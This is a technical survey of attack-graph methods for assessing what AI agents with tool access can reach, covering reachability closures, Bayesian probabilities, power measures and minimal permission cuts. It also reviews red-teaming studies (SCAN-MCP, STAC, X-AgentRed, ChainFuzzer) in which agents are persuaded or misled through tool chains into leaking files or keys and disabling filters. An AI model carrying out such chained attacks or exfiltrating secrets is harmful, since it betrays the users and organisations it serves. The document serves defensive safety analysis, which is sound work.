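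A closure computed from an agent's original permissions includes everything the agent could have done before any were revoked. If the revocation comes before the agent acts, this closure overstates what the agent can do. A more dangerous mistake is to recompute the closure after the revocation using only the remaining permissions. The agent may already have copied a file, saved a password or created another account, and the new starting list has to include these.

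Sometimes a step becomes possible only when a condition stops being true. For example, an agent might switch off a filter that stops secrets from leaving. If the list contains only "the filter is on", that condition stays true throughout the calculation, so a step that needs the filter to be off can never happen, and the deployment would look safe when it isn't. Ammann's method doesn't allow preconditions that require something to be false, so the analyst has to add "the filter is off" as a separate condition that the agent can make true. NetSPA similarly did not model an attacker who changed a firewall's rules to let more traffic through, so it could miss machines that the attacker could then reach.

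Monotonicity also hides the benefit of any safeguard that works by taking a permission away. In one of Meta's examples, an agent loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. In a monotone calculation, the agent keeps that ability, so the closure would include a leak that the safeguard prevents. A state graph would exclude the leak, provided that the agent can't regain the ability.

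If the closure doesn't contain the forbidden outcome, the agent can't reach it, even though the closure ignores these losses, provided that the lists of conditions and steps are complete. If the closure does contain it, the analyst must still check whether the agent would lose a condition it needs on the way there. A state graph of the few conditions involved may be small enough to settle this.

### Computing time and missing knowledge

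Computing a closure takes little time for most agents. With 1,000 conditions and 1,000 steps, Ammann's bound is a billion simple operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Takashita's coding agent had only 143 tools. The closure also includes chains of any length without listing each one.

Building a full state graph takes much more computing, and so does listing every chain, which is one reason to limit their length. SCAN-MCP limits its chains to four tools. Sheyner and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of attack steps to block is also very hard in general.

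None of this computation can make up for a missing step. Lippmann and Ingols found that most early tools required someone to enter by hand what each attack needs and achieves. According to one study they reviewed, this could take from ten minutes to hours per attack. Many tools also needed a list of which machines could contact each other. Some built this list by scanning the network, but a scan from one address tests only a few of a firewall's rules and can miss many connections.

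NetSPA instead read the firewalls' rules directly to work out which machines could contact each other, and this could take longer than building the graph. In a simulated network of 517 machines, Lippmann and colleagues increased the number of firewall rules from one to 2,000, and the total time rose from four seconds to 90 minutes. Building the graph took only a quarter of a second each time, and working out which machines could contact each other took nearly all the rest.

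Lippmann and colleagues assumed the worst when details about a flaw were missing, so NetSPA treated an attack as certain to succeed if the attacker could contact a machine with a flaw. They cited a study in which about 70% of the flaws announced in the first half of 2004 were easy to exploit. When attackers needed special code, somebody published it an average of six days after the flaw was announced.

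Analysts have less information about AI agents than about computer networks. Public databases list thousands of software flaws, but ATAG's database of attacks on language models is tiny. A program can read a firewall's rules, but nobody has a complete set of rules for what a model will do with a piece of text. An analyst can assume that every attempt to persuade the model succeeds, just as NetSPA assumed that every attack would. The analyst then doesn't need to know whether each listed step would work, but the analysis still misses any tool that the agent loads later and any effect that nobody wrote down.

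For agents, then, missing knowledge is usually a tighter limit than computing time. Janse van Rensburg notes in *Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs on Computer Networks* (2018) that defenders could easily choose which weaknesses to fix if they had an accurate, current and detailed graph.

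## Measuring reach and choosing what to remove

A team can't tell by looking at a graph with thousands of nodes whether to approve an agent or which permission to remove first. Researchers have proposed ways to summarize a graph as a number, and ways to find the fewest changes that block every route to a forbidden outcome.

### Counting conditions, steps and paths

The simplest measures need only the graph itself. Probabilities need an estimate for each step as well.

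| Measure | Value for the build-log agent | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the forbidden outcome is reachable | Yes | One obscure route counts as much as fifty easy ones |
| Number of reachable conditions | 6, including 4 true at the start | A trivial condition counts as much as a forbidden one |
| Length of the shortest path | 2 steps | Two hard steps may be less likely to succeed than five easy ones |
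| Number of paths | 1 | Many paths may depend on the same step |
| Probability of reaching the outcome | Depends on the estimates | The estimates may be little better than guesses |

Only the yes-or-no answer can justify approving a deployment. If the forbidden outcome is reachable, the team can use the other measures to compare two deployments or find out whether a change helped.

Summary measures of an attack graph can easily mislead. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2016) reviews published measures, including the shortest path, the number of paths, the average path length and the share of a network's assets that an attacker can take over. It criticizes most of them for ignoring how hard each step is and how much the paths depend on each other. The average path length can also make a deployment look safer when the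 attacker has gained an option. If the only path has three steps and somebody adds a tool that opens a nine-step path, the average rises from three to six, although the attacker can still use the three-step path.

The number of paths is a poor measure of how much work a repair would take. If ten paths all begin by reading the same log, removing access to that log blocks all ten, but if they share no steps, the team has to block at least ten steps.

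One way to improve the count of reachable conditions is to weight each condition by the harm it would do. *FASHION* (Callahan, Curry and colleagues, 2020) does this for computer networks by adding up the impact of everything the attacker can reach. With weights, publishing a key can count a hundred times as much as reading a harmless log. Somebody has to choose the weights, but a plain count also weights the conditions, by treating them all as equally harmful.

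### Putting probabilities on the graph

A Bayesian attack graph gives every node a probability. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Mace and colleagues, 2020) sets out the two usual rules. In their simplest form, the rules use p for the chance that a step works once its conditions are true, and P for the overall chance that a step happens or a condition becomes true.

A step needs all its conditions, so their probabilities multiply:

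P(step) = p × P(condition 1) × P(condition 2) × …

If several steps can bring about the same condition, it fails to come about only if all of them fail:

P(condition) = 1 − (1 − P(step 1)) × (1 − P(step 2)) × …

Suppose the build-log agent could find the secret key in either the log or a settings file. With made-up numbers, it has a 60% chance of getting the key from the log on any one task and a 50% chance of getting it from the file. The chance that it gets the key from at least one of them is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If an agent that holds the key has a 10% chance of pasting it into a comment, and the other conditions are certain, the chance of a leak is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Removing the agent's access to the settings file would reduce this to 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

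Both rules assume that the events are independent, which is wrong if they share a cause. Suppose the agent looks in either place only when it follows a planted instruction, which happens half the time. When it does, each place yields the key with probability 0.8.

| Forbidden outcome | Assuming independence | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent gets the key from at least one place | 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.48 |
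| The agent gets the key from both places | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 |

Assuming that two routes are independent overstates the danger when either route is enough. When the outcome needs both, for example because each place holds half the key, the assumption makes the danger look half as large as it is. Matthews and colleagues give an example of the overstatement from a small company network, where two routes to the same condition started from a single attacker. Assuming independence gave a probability of 0.7795, while an exact calculation gave 0.7104.

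In an attack on an AI agent, the steps' chances of success are linked because the same model usually carries out many of them. A model that has followed a planted instruction at one step may well still be following it at the next. Multiplying separately measured success rates, as ATAG's path score does, could therefore seriously understate the chance of completing a long chain of steps.

An analyst can also update the probabilities as evidence comes in. In one example from Muñoz-González and colleagues, an attacker had a 79.9% chance of taking over a company's database server. After an alarm showed that the attacker had control of the mail server, the chance rose to 84.8%. Repairing the flaw that led from the mail server to the database reduced the chance to 24.2%. It stayed above zero because the attacker still had another route.

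### Where the probabilities come from

Researchers commonly estimate the probability that an attacker can exploit a network flaw from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public system for rating how serious a flaw is. Matthews and colleagues set this probability at 0.71 if the attack's CVSS complexity was low, 0.61 if it was medium or unknown, and 0.35 if it was high. In *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015) point out that CVSS scores were meant to describe a flaw's impact, and that researchers use them as probabilities for lack of anything better. Muñoz-González and colleagues prefer to use the part of the score that covers how hard a flaw is to exploit.

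Their 2015 model also leaves out insiders, undiscovered flaws and social engineering (tricking people into helping), and it assumes that all attackers have the same skills. These simplifications are common in network research but would be serious omissions in a model of an AI agent. An agent is much like an insider because it starts with real access, and prompt injection is similar to social engineering.

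If only some of the probabilities are known, an analyst can assume the worst about the rest. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) separates the states where the analyst knows how likely each next step is from those where the analyst doesn't. For a state with known probabilities, the attacker's chance of success is the average of the chances after each possible step, weighted by how likely that step is. For the other states, the analyst assumes that the attacker picks the step with the best chance of success. A program repeats this calculation across the graph until the values stop changing.

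In their example, an attacker wants to take over a machine without being noticed, and the best plan has a 0.2 chance of working. This plan enters through a neighboring machine, because nobody monitors the connection between the two. The researchers tried two remedies:

- Monitoring that connection reduced the chance to 0.025.
- Monitoring the target machine itself reduced it to 0.16.

The probabilities were invented, but the example shows why the analyst has to recalculate the whole graph. Once the connection is monitored, the old plan has only a 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005 chance of going unnoticed. If the attacker skips the neighbor and attacks the target directly, the chance is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. An analyst who rechecked only the old plan would estimate the remaining risk at a fifth of its actual value.

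### Exact and approximate calculation

A program could account for shared causes exactly by listing every combination of true and false nodes with its probability. Muñoz-González and colleagues calculated that this would need 8,192 gigabytes of memory for a graph of 40 nodes. Calculating these probabilities exactly is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

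Many graphs are easier to analyze than the worst case. The 2015 paper used the junction tree algorithm, which groups nodes into overlapping clusters, calculates within each cluster, and passes the results between clusters. Its running time grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster, so it works best when the graph consists of small groups with few links between them. On random graphs with 130 nodes and at most two links into each node, it took less than a second on average, compared with almost 1,000 seconds for an older exact method called variable elimination. It could handle 1,000 nodes if they were in groups of ten.

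For larger graphs, the 2016 paper used loopy belief propagation, in which each node repeatedly sends its neighbors an estimate based on the estimates it has received, until the estimates settle. Running time grew in proportion to the number of nodes, for graphs of up to thousands of nodes, and the root mean square error was below 0.03.

Both methods expect a graph without cycles, but MulVAL's graphs often have them. An attacker might use a workstation to break into a web server, or use the web server to infect the workstation. If a program followed these links repeatedly, an attacker's success at one machine would keep raising the estimate for that machine. Analysts often deleted a link to break the cycle, but this can remove a route that an attacker could take. Matthews and colleagues instead keep every link and let each node contribute only once to a given result.

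Their program handled 15,000 nodes in about 155 minutes, even when every node except the starting facts was part of a cycle. On three realistic networks of 10 to 15 computers, whose graphs had between 1,053 and 2,341 nodes, it took 3 to 12 seconds. Its answers are approximate and differed from exact results by an average of 0.011, but the researchers could make this comparison only on cycle-free graphs of up to 26 nodes. The error could be quite different on large graphs with cycles.

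For an AI agent, the input probabilities are likely to cause much bigger errors than the approximation does. Changing one step from "low" to "medium" complexity lowers its probability by 0.10, more than three times the typical error of loopy belief propagation. Probabilities are most useful for ranking repairs, and a team should check whether the ranking holds under reasonable changes to the inputs. They are a poor basis for approval, since a low estimate might only reflect inputs that were guessed too low.

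### General measures of power

Separately, researchers mostly in reinforcement learning and artificial life have tried to define an agent's power without first specifying a forbidden outcome. Three of their measures resemble a count of reachable states, but each accounts for something that a count leaves out. No one appears to have published a calculation of any of them on the attack graph of an AI agent's deployment.

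**POWER.** Turner and colleagues introduced this measure in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, published in 2021. It is the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent could do from its current state if it acted perfectly. A goal is a reward function R, which gives each state a value. The definition is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from state s with the best plan. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the chosen range of goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent gets whatever it does, and the fraction at the front returns the result to the scale of a single reward.

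Suppose an agent can move to any one of n states and then stays there forever. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others, POWER is the average value of the highest reward, which is n / (n + 1). With one option it is 0.5, with two it is about 0.67, and with ten it is about 0.91. Adding a second option therefore raises POWER by about 0.17, while adding an eleventh raises it by less than 0.01. A plain count of options would rise by one in both cases.

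POWER also accounts for time and for choices that exclude each other. A closure includes both possible uses of a one-use token, but POWER treats them as alternatives because it follows the agent through actual states. To calculate POWER, an analyst needs a state graph and a range of goals to average over, and the choice of goals can change the result.

**Empowerment.** Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed this measure in 2005, in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what its sensors later detect, though researchers often use the state of the world instead. In that version,

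empowerment = max I(A; S)

where A is a sequence of actions, S is the state afterward, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can bring about in a given number of steps, so eight possible states give three bits. If results are random, empowerment can be lower than the logarithm of that count. For example, if an agent has two buttons that each turn a light on or off at random, it can reach two states but cannot control which one occurs, so its empowerment is zero.

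Empowerment therefore distinguishes what an agent can control from what might merely happen. This is useful for studying deliberate action, but it can miss accidents. If an agent sometimes leaks a key at random, whatever it is trying to do, the leak adds nothing to its empowerment because the agent doesn't control it, even though a forbidden outcome is reachable.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner adapted the idea to language models in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025). Their method, EELMA, uses records of an agent's text interactions to estimate how much information its actions carry about later states. They tested it on language games and more realistic web-browsing tasks. The estimates correlated strongly with the agents' average task success, and moments of high empowerment were often turning points in a task. The researchers also studied the effects of model size,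 memory length, step-by-step reasoning and the complexity of the environment.

These results suggest that EELMA can compare agents without a separate test for every goal. However, it estimates "effective" empowerment, which depends on how the agent actually acts, and doesn't search for the best possible way of choosing actions. If an agent always declined to use a dangerous tool, the estimate would not include what the tool could do. EELMA's estimate therefore reflects both ability and propensity, and can be much lower than the agent's reachable power.

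**Relative reachability.** Krakovna and colleagues designed this measure to discourage an agent from causing unnecessary side effects. They describe it in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, first released in 2018. It compares the states the agent can still reach after acting with those it could have reached if it had done nothing:

penalty = (1 / |S|) × Σ max(R₀(s) − R₁(s), 0)

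The sum covers all |S| states. R₀(s) measures how easily the agent could have reached state s after doing nothing, and R₁(s) how easily it can reach s now. In the simplest version, each is 1 if the state is reachable and 0 if it isn't. Suppose there are ten states, and the agent could have reached eight of them after doing nothing. If its action puts two of those eight out of reach, the penalty is 0.2, even if it also makes other states reachable.

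This measure could detect damage that a count of reachable conditions misses, such as an agent deleting the only backup of a file. The closure calculation can't provide this measure, because under monotonicity no condition ever becomes unreachable, so the penalty would always be zero. Krakovna and colleagues tested their measure in small grid worlds, which have far fewer states than a company's computer systems.

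None of the three measures accounts for which states are harmful unless someone adds weights. An agent that gains control of a thousand harmless settings could score higher than one that gains a single route to the payroll system. The measures could help a team notice an unexpected increase in an agent's options, but if the team already knows which states must never occur, checking whether the agent can reach them is more direct.

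### Finding the smallest cut

Suppose the agent can reach the forbidden outcome and the team wants to block it by removing as few steps as possible. Jha and colleagues call a set of steps critical if every path to that outcome uses at least one of them. Removing a critical set blocks every path, so the team needs to find the smallest one.

They showed that this is equivalent to a well-known puzzle called the hitting set problem. Given several sets of items, the puzzle is to choose as few items as possible so that every set contains at least one. For an attack graph, each set holds the steps that one path uses. Their example has three:

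- {s₁, s₂}
- {s₂, s₃}
- {s₂}

The smallest cut removes only s₂, because s₂ is in all three sets. They give {s₁, s₂} as a critical set, which also hits all three, but removing s₁ is unnecessary.

Jha and colleagues proved that the problem is hard by converting in the other direction, from the puzzle to an attack graph. Each set becomes a separate path from the start to the goal, with one link for each of s₁, s₂ and s₃, in that order. If the set contains the item, the link carries the item's label. Otherwise the link is blank, and the attacker can cross it freely. The example becomes a graph with 11 states. The same construction works for any hitting set puzzle, so a fast method for finding the smallest cut would also solve every such puzzle quickly. The hitting set problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Finding the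 smallest cut is therefore NP-complete too.

A program can check a proposed cut by deleting the links the cut covers and looking for a remaining path to the goal. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

Sheyner and Wing, in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, show how much the choice of step can matter. Their example network had an attack graph with 362 states. Removing one way to steal an employee's login reduced it to 213 states, and then removing one way to gain full control of a machine reduced it to 66. The graph was 82% smaller, but attacks were still possible. They then used their program to find a single step that every attack in the original graph depended on. It only let the attacker scan the internal network for programs to attack, so a reviewer looking for the most harmful step would probably have overlooked it.

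That cut, however, assumes that the attacker must run the scan. Sheyner and Wing made the scan a precondition for a later attack because an attacker usually needs it to find the weak program, but one who guessed correctly could skip it. Before relying on a cut, an analyst should check whether each step it blocks is necessary or only usual.

### Searching for permissions to remove

Jha and colleagues distinguish the steps an attacker takes from the measures that block them, since one measure can block several steps. For an AI agent, a measure might be revoking a permission, which blocks every tool call that needs it. Finding the smallest set of measures that stops the attacker from reaching the goal is also NP-complete.

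Their method first finds a small set of steps to block and then looks for a small set of measures that blocks them, so it can miss the best answer. Suppose one cut has two steps that need different permissions, and another has three steps that all need the same permission. The method would choose the two-step cut and revoke two permissions when one would be enough. A team that wants to revoke as few permissions as possible should search over sets of permissions directly.

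For large graphs, Jha and colleagues propose a greedy method. It removes the step that appears in the most sets, then repeats the process on whatever paths remain. In their three-set example, it picks s₂ first and is finished. The result is never more than H(d) times as large as the smallest cut, where d is the largest number of sets that share a step and

H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d

If d is 1,000, H(d) is about 7.5. The guarantee is weak, but a greedy cut still blocks every path, so an imperfect answer only means that the team imposes some unnecessary restrictions.

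The problem may be manageable for a single agent. If each of the 143 tools in Takashita's inventory had its own permission, there would be 487,487 ways to remove up to three of them, and a program could recompute the closure for each. The search becomes impractical when the smallest cut is large, because there are about 700 trillion ways to choose ten tools out of 143. The search also has to allow for any shell that could replace the removed tools.

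### The cost to useful work

An agent with no permissions can't reach anything, but it is also useless. The smallest cut can also leave an agent useless, because it treats every removal as equally harmful to the agent's work.

The build-log agent has four cuts of size one, because its leak needs all four of the starting conditions:

| Condition removed | What the team loses |
| --- | --- |
| The agent may read logs | The agent can't investigate failed builds |
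| The agent may post comments | Somebody else has to post its findings |
| The issue page is public | Outsiders can't follow the discussion |
| The log contains a secret key | Probably nothing, if the build doesn't need to print it |

A search for the fewest permissions to revoke would cover only the first two rows. It would miss the easiest repair, which is in the last row, because that repair leaves the agent's permissions unchanged.

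Callahan and colleagues' program, FASHION, considers useful work as well as risk when it decides which connections to allow in a computer network. It scores each arrangement on the value of the traffic it delivers and on the remaining risk, and the user sets how much weight each gets. With all the weight on security, the program always blocked traffic at the entrance, which made the network perfectly safe from outsiders but also cut it off from the outside world.

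A toy example has six connections worth ten units in total. Allowing all of them lets an attacker reach two important targets. Blocking the outside connection, worth three units, stops the attacker completely. Callahan and colleagues present a compromise that keeps the outside connection and blocks two internal ones, worth one unit and two units. The attacker can then take over the first machine but can't reach either target. By the paper's values, the compromise gives up as much value as blocking the outside connection and leaves more risk, so it makes sense only if the outside connection is worth more than three units. Results like this depend heavily on the values assigned to each kind of work.

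The ideal measure of risk would multiply each condition's probability by its impact and add the results. Calculating this for a single arrangement of 128 computers took up to 100 seconds, which is too slow for a program that has to compare many. FASHION instead combines the total impact of everything reachable with the likelihood and impact of the attacker's best path. The combination worked better than either part alone. When the program considered only the best path, the actual risk hardly changed unless the program blocked the entrance. Average running times in the main tests ranged from 22 seconds for some networks of 54 computers to 43 minutes for some with 250.

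Removing risk disrupted some of the simulated networks much more than others. In one with 98 connections, FASHION removed all the risk by blocking 15, because the vulnerable machines did little important work. In another, 11 of the 15 other computers needed to contact the same vulnerable machine, so isolating it meant losing a lot of useful work. The same problem arises when an AI agent's main job depends on its most dangerous permission. Its team may have to accept some risk, redesign the job or have a person carry out the dangerous step.

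The best set of restrictions can also change completely as a team gives more weight to security. In one network, FASHION first blocked three internal connections and no external ones. As the weight on security increased, it blocked 23 internal connections and seven external ones. At the next setting, it blocked 48 external connections and allowed all the internal ones again, because an attacker who couldn't get in couldn't use them. A team that kept adding restrictions without reconsidering the earlier ones would have kept 23 internal restrictions that no longer made the network safer.

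## Checking the graph against the running system

An attack graph may contain a path that nobody could follow, and the team then removes permissions unnecessarily. It may also lack a path that exists, and the team may then approve a dangerous deployment. An analyst can look for false paths by trying the paths in the graph. Missing paths are harder to find because this test covers only paths already in the graph.

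### MulVAL against human attackers

In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) compared MulVAL's predictions with real break-ins. They set up 199 machines in eight fictitious organizations, scanned them for flaws, and used MulVAL to predict which ones an attacker could take over. Two teams of security specialists then attacked the networks for two days. The teams took over 29% of the machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise. Their success rate was less than a third as high on the machines it had classed as possible to compromise.

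Some machines may have survived only because the teams ran out of time, so the test is weak evidence about false paths, though much better evidence about missing ones. Sommestad and Sandström mainly blamed the flaw scanner and the way MulVAL interpreted its output, and saw little reason to doubt MulVAL's reasoning. Earlier research they cite found that such scanners detect only about half of a network's flaws. The 29% may be unusually high, since the machines were more vulnerable than a typical company's and their scripted users clicked every link they received.

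### How SCAN-MCP proposes chains

The literature covered here includes no similar contest for a graph of an AI agent's tools. The closest work is on SCAN-MCP, which Zha and colleagues described in November 2026. SCAN-MCP builds a graph from an MCP server's code, and analysts then tested a sample of the paths.

For each tool, SCAN-MCP first finds the function that runs when an agent calls it. A language model suggests the function, and SCAN-MCP accepts the suggestion only if the function is in the server's own code, the surrounding code ties it to the tool, and it appears at the location the model gave. SCAN-MCP then extracts that function and the server's other functions that it calls. It does not examine the code of external libraries.

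A language model next summarizes each extract. The summary describes what the tool does, where data enters it, and which sensitive operations it performs, such as writing a file or running a command. The model then considers every ordered pair of tools on the server, which makes 90 pairs for a server with ten tools, and answers two questions about each pair:

- Could the first tool's output, or something it changes, feed into the second?
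- Could the first tool bring about a condition that the second needs?

The program links the tools if either answer is yes. It keeps a chain of links only if the chain also passes these fixed checks:

- The chain starts at a tool that takes in untrusted input.
- It ends at a tool that can affect the server or expose something to the network.
- It never visits the same tool twice.
- At least one link carries data.
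- It has no more than three links, and so no more than four tools.

These checks remove chains with the wrong shape, but they can't establish that a link is real. That depends on the model's answers, which at this stage are based on tool names and summaries, not code. In a sample of 100 servers, the model rejected about 79% of candidate links. Zha and colleagues reviewed the links it kept and judged 98.4% of them correct, but they did not measure how many of the rejected links were real.

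### Candidates, reports and confirmed findings

SCAN-MCP's results have three levels of assurance, and most of its published numbers belong to the middle one.

| Level | What has happened | What it establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate | A possible flaw passed the fixed checks | The path has a plausible shape |
| Reported finding | A language model also wrote a test and named an effect to look for, such as a new file | Somebody could test the path |
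| Confirmed finding | An analyst ran the test on an isolated machine and saw that effect | The path works in that setup |

Zha and colleagues collected their servers between April and July 2025. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports from 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. Of these reports, 8,422 (31%) concerned chains and the rest single tools. The analysts did not try to confirm most of the reports, but they checked all 150 from the sample of 100 servers and confirmed 124 (83%), including 19 of the 20 about chains. Some of the other 26 may also be real, because the analysts could not run certain tests without an account or an outside service.

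The analysts ran the last tool of each confirmed chain by itself, with the same starting state and privileges as the full chain. It reproduced none of the 19 effects, even when they tried repeated and re-encoded inputs.

One chain leaked a private file to an outside website through a widely used browser tool. The tool's maintainers at first considered the report outside their security policy, but about two weeks later they changed how the tool handles files, which fixed the problem.

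### Why the reports do not measure prevalence

Analysts confirmed 19 of the 20 chain reports they checked (95%), but this sample is not enough to conclude that about 8,000 of the 8,422 chains are real. The 95% interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%, and it should be wider still because the 19 confirmed chains came from just nine servers.

Analysts checked 20 chain reports. None came from servers with at least 50 tools, which produced 31% of all chain reports. Two-tool chains made up 55% of the checked reports, compared with 40.5% overall. SCAN-MCP's accuracy on big servers and long chains is therefore largely unknown.

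Several reports can also describe the same defect. Zha and colleagues grouped reports that shared a server version, a final tool and a type of flaw, which reduced the 8,422 chain reports to 6,848 groups, and some of those groups may still have a common cause. The 31% is a share of reports, so it does not mean that 31% of servers have a dangerous chain. The sample is a better guide to how many do, and at least nine of its 100 servers had a chain that worked.

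### What the filters throw away

SCAN-MCP also has filters that check the code for evidence of each proposed flaw and reject malformed tests. Zha and colleagues switched off these filters and repeated the analysis on the same 100 servers.

| | With filters | Without filters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports | 150 | 519 |
| Confirmed findings | 124 | 168 |
| Share of reports confirmed | 83% | 32% |
| Confirmed chains | 19 of 20 | 27 of 96 |

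The unfiltered version found everything the full version had found and 44 more real flaws, eight of them chains. Analysts had to check 369 more reports to find those 44, about eight for each flaw. A developer looking for flaws to fix may reasonably prefer the filters, but they are a serious problem for an analyst who has to show that an agent can't reach a forbidden outcome, because they hid eight of the 27 working chains.

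Even the unfiltered version misses any flaw the language model doesn't propose. Results from other scans give some idea of how many that could be. Tencent's scanner A.I.G found 43 confirmed single-tool flaws that the full SCAN-MCP had missed. SCAN-MCP's language model, run on the raw code without the rest of the system, found 44 that the full system had missed. The 105 confirmed single-tool flaws that SCAN-MCP found are therefore at most about 70% of the total in those servers.

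There is no comparable check for chains. The language model alone found six chains, all of which SCAN-MCP also found, and the other scanners analyzed one tool at a time.

SCAN-MCP also leaves some chains out of its search. It excludes the 10.7% of tools that it could not match to their code, limits chains to four tools, and examines one server at a time. If an agent gets its database tool from one server and its chat tool from another, SCAN-MCP would not check whether the agent could post customer records in the chat.

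### STAC

SCAN-MCP's analysts called the tools themselves, so their tests could not show whether a model would carry out a chain. Li, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *STAC*, using chains of two to six tool calls in which only the last call looks harmful. Their system first runs each chain in a simulated environment and repairs calls that fail. It then writes a conversation in which the agent appears to have made every call except the last. A language model playing the user gets up to three messages to persuade the agent to make the last call.

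Li and colleagues ran 483 cases on each of eight models. On average, the attack had succeeded in 80.0% of cases after one message, 88.9% after two and 91.2% after three. The agents recognized the harm and refused in fewer than 4% of cases.

These rates are much higher than the chance that an arbitrary chain would work in a real deployment, because the benchmark contains only chains that had already run successfully. The agent also did not have to carry out the earlier calls, and the simulated attacker had full knowledge of the tools and data. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with real MCP servers for files and web browsing, where the attacker could see only the tools' definitions. The success rate fell to 35.5%, or 12.5% when the attacker had no prepared chain. All these figures come from single runs, and GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged the results.

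### X-AgentRed

STAC relies on a language model to generate chains, and models tend to suggest familiar combinations. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) chooses chains from a graph instead. A language model lists what each tool needs, what it changes and what harm it could do. The graph links one tool to another if an effect of the first could meet a requirement of the second. For 914 tools from 30 simulated services, this gave 29,367 links. A link covers only one requirement, so a path through the graph may still fail because a tool needs something else.

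X-AgentRed picks a harm, starts from a tool that could cause it, and follows links backward at random. It then writes a harmless user request and a starting situation in which the path could do damage. The agent has to carry out the whole task and receives follow-up messages if no harm occurs. Two language models judge the result, and a scenario counts as harmful only if both agree that real harm occurred and that the user's requests were harmless. After a success, X-AgentRed tries other tools in the less important steps. If something blocked the path, it adds steps to supply what was missing.

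Jung and colleagues tested 250 scenarios from each system on each of four models:

| Model | Harmful scenarios, X-AgentRed | Harmful scenarios, STAC | Tools used, X-AgentRed | Tools used, STAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% | 6.0% | 37.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 14.0% | 47.6% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 9.6% | 37.4% | 12.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% | 12.4% | 43.8% | 14.2% |
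| Average | 19.2% | 10.5% | 41.5% | 13.9% |

STAC's average here is 10.5%, compared with 91.2% in its own evaluation. The models here were newer, the agents had to carry out every step themselves, and two judges had to agree. Nobody has worked out how much each change contributed to the drop. The four models faced the same 250 STAC scenarios, so the range from 6% to 14% mostly reflects differences between the models rather than differences in what the services allowed.

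X-AgentRed's average also depends on the judging rule, and would rise from 19.2% to 43.1% if one judge's verdict were enough. Claude Opus 4.8 made up the services' responses, so a success shows that a path works in the simulation, but a real service might have rejected one of the calls. SCAN-MCP's analysts ran the servers' actual code, which is stronger evidence that a path exists.

### How much the tests cover

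The percentages of tools in the table are a simple measure of coverage:

tool coverage = number of different tools used in the tests / number of tools available

X-AgentRed covered about three times as many tools as STAC, but it still left more than half of the tools unused with any one model. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes coverage measures for agents, points out that tool coverage counts a single call with a trivial input as much as a thorough test. It therefore measures the coverage of paths, states, boundary cases and models separately.

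Tests with full tool coverage can also miss every dangerous path. Suppose a tester has the build-log agent read a log in one task and post a greeting in another. The tests used both tools, so coverage is 100%, but they never gave the agent a chance to post the key.

There are far too many paths to cover in the same way. X-AgentRed's 1,000 runs produced 998 different sequences of tools, compared with 866 for STAC. But each tool in X-AgentRed's graph links to about 32 others on average. If every tool linked to exactly 32, there would be about 30 million sequences of four tools, and many of X-AgentRed's paths were longer. Testers have to choose which paths to try, and a high count of different sequences doesn't show that they chose well.

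Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure what existing safety tests miss. They turned the failures in three test collections into rules, gave the rules to an agent, and generated new cases to see which still led to unsafe behavior. With GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 12.8% to 78.0% of the new cases led to unsafe behavior, depending on the environment. With GPT-5, in a smaller set of environments, the range was 6.6% to 13.4%, so the measure depends on the model as well as on the tests. In two environments where Chen and colleagues varied the number of new cases, the rate rose and then leveled off. They may have found most of the gaps, or their generator may only have stopped producing new kinds of cases. They consider complete coverage unattainable because there is no limit to the possible interactions.

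According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), there is no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent has been tested enough. Developers' own tests often leave large gaps even in ordinary code. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the decisions that the program around a model makes based on the model's output. Decisions about tool actions had the best coverage, but the tests had tried every outcome for only 38% of them.

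### When a test fails

A failed test is only weak evidence that a path is closed, partly because models behave differently from run to run. If a path works one time in 20, ten independent tests have about a 60% chance of missing it.

The wording of the request can matter even more. In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) checked 200 possible chains from 20 popular agent applications by hand and judged that in 183 of them, each tool's output could feed the next. Agents completed the chain in 27% of runs with the first version of each request, and in 95% after a program had revised the requests. The tools and permissions stayed the same, so most of the early failures came from the requests.

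Wu and colleagues then tested 100 flaws they had already confirmed. The original harmful inputs produced the expected effect in 18% of attempts, while altered versions did so in 89%. A tester who tried only the original inputs would have seen most attempts fail, even though the flaws existed.

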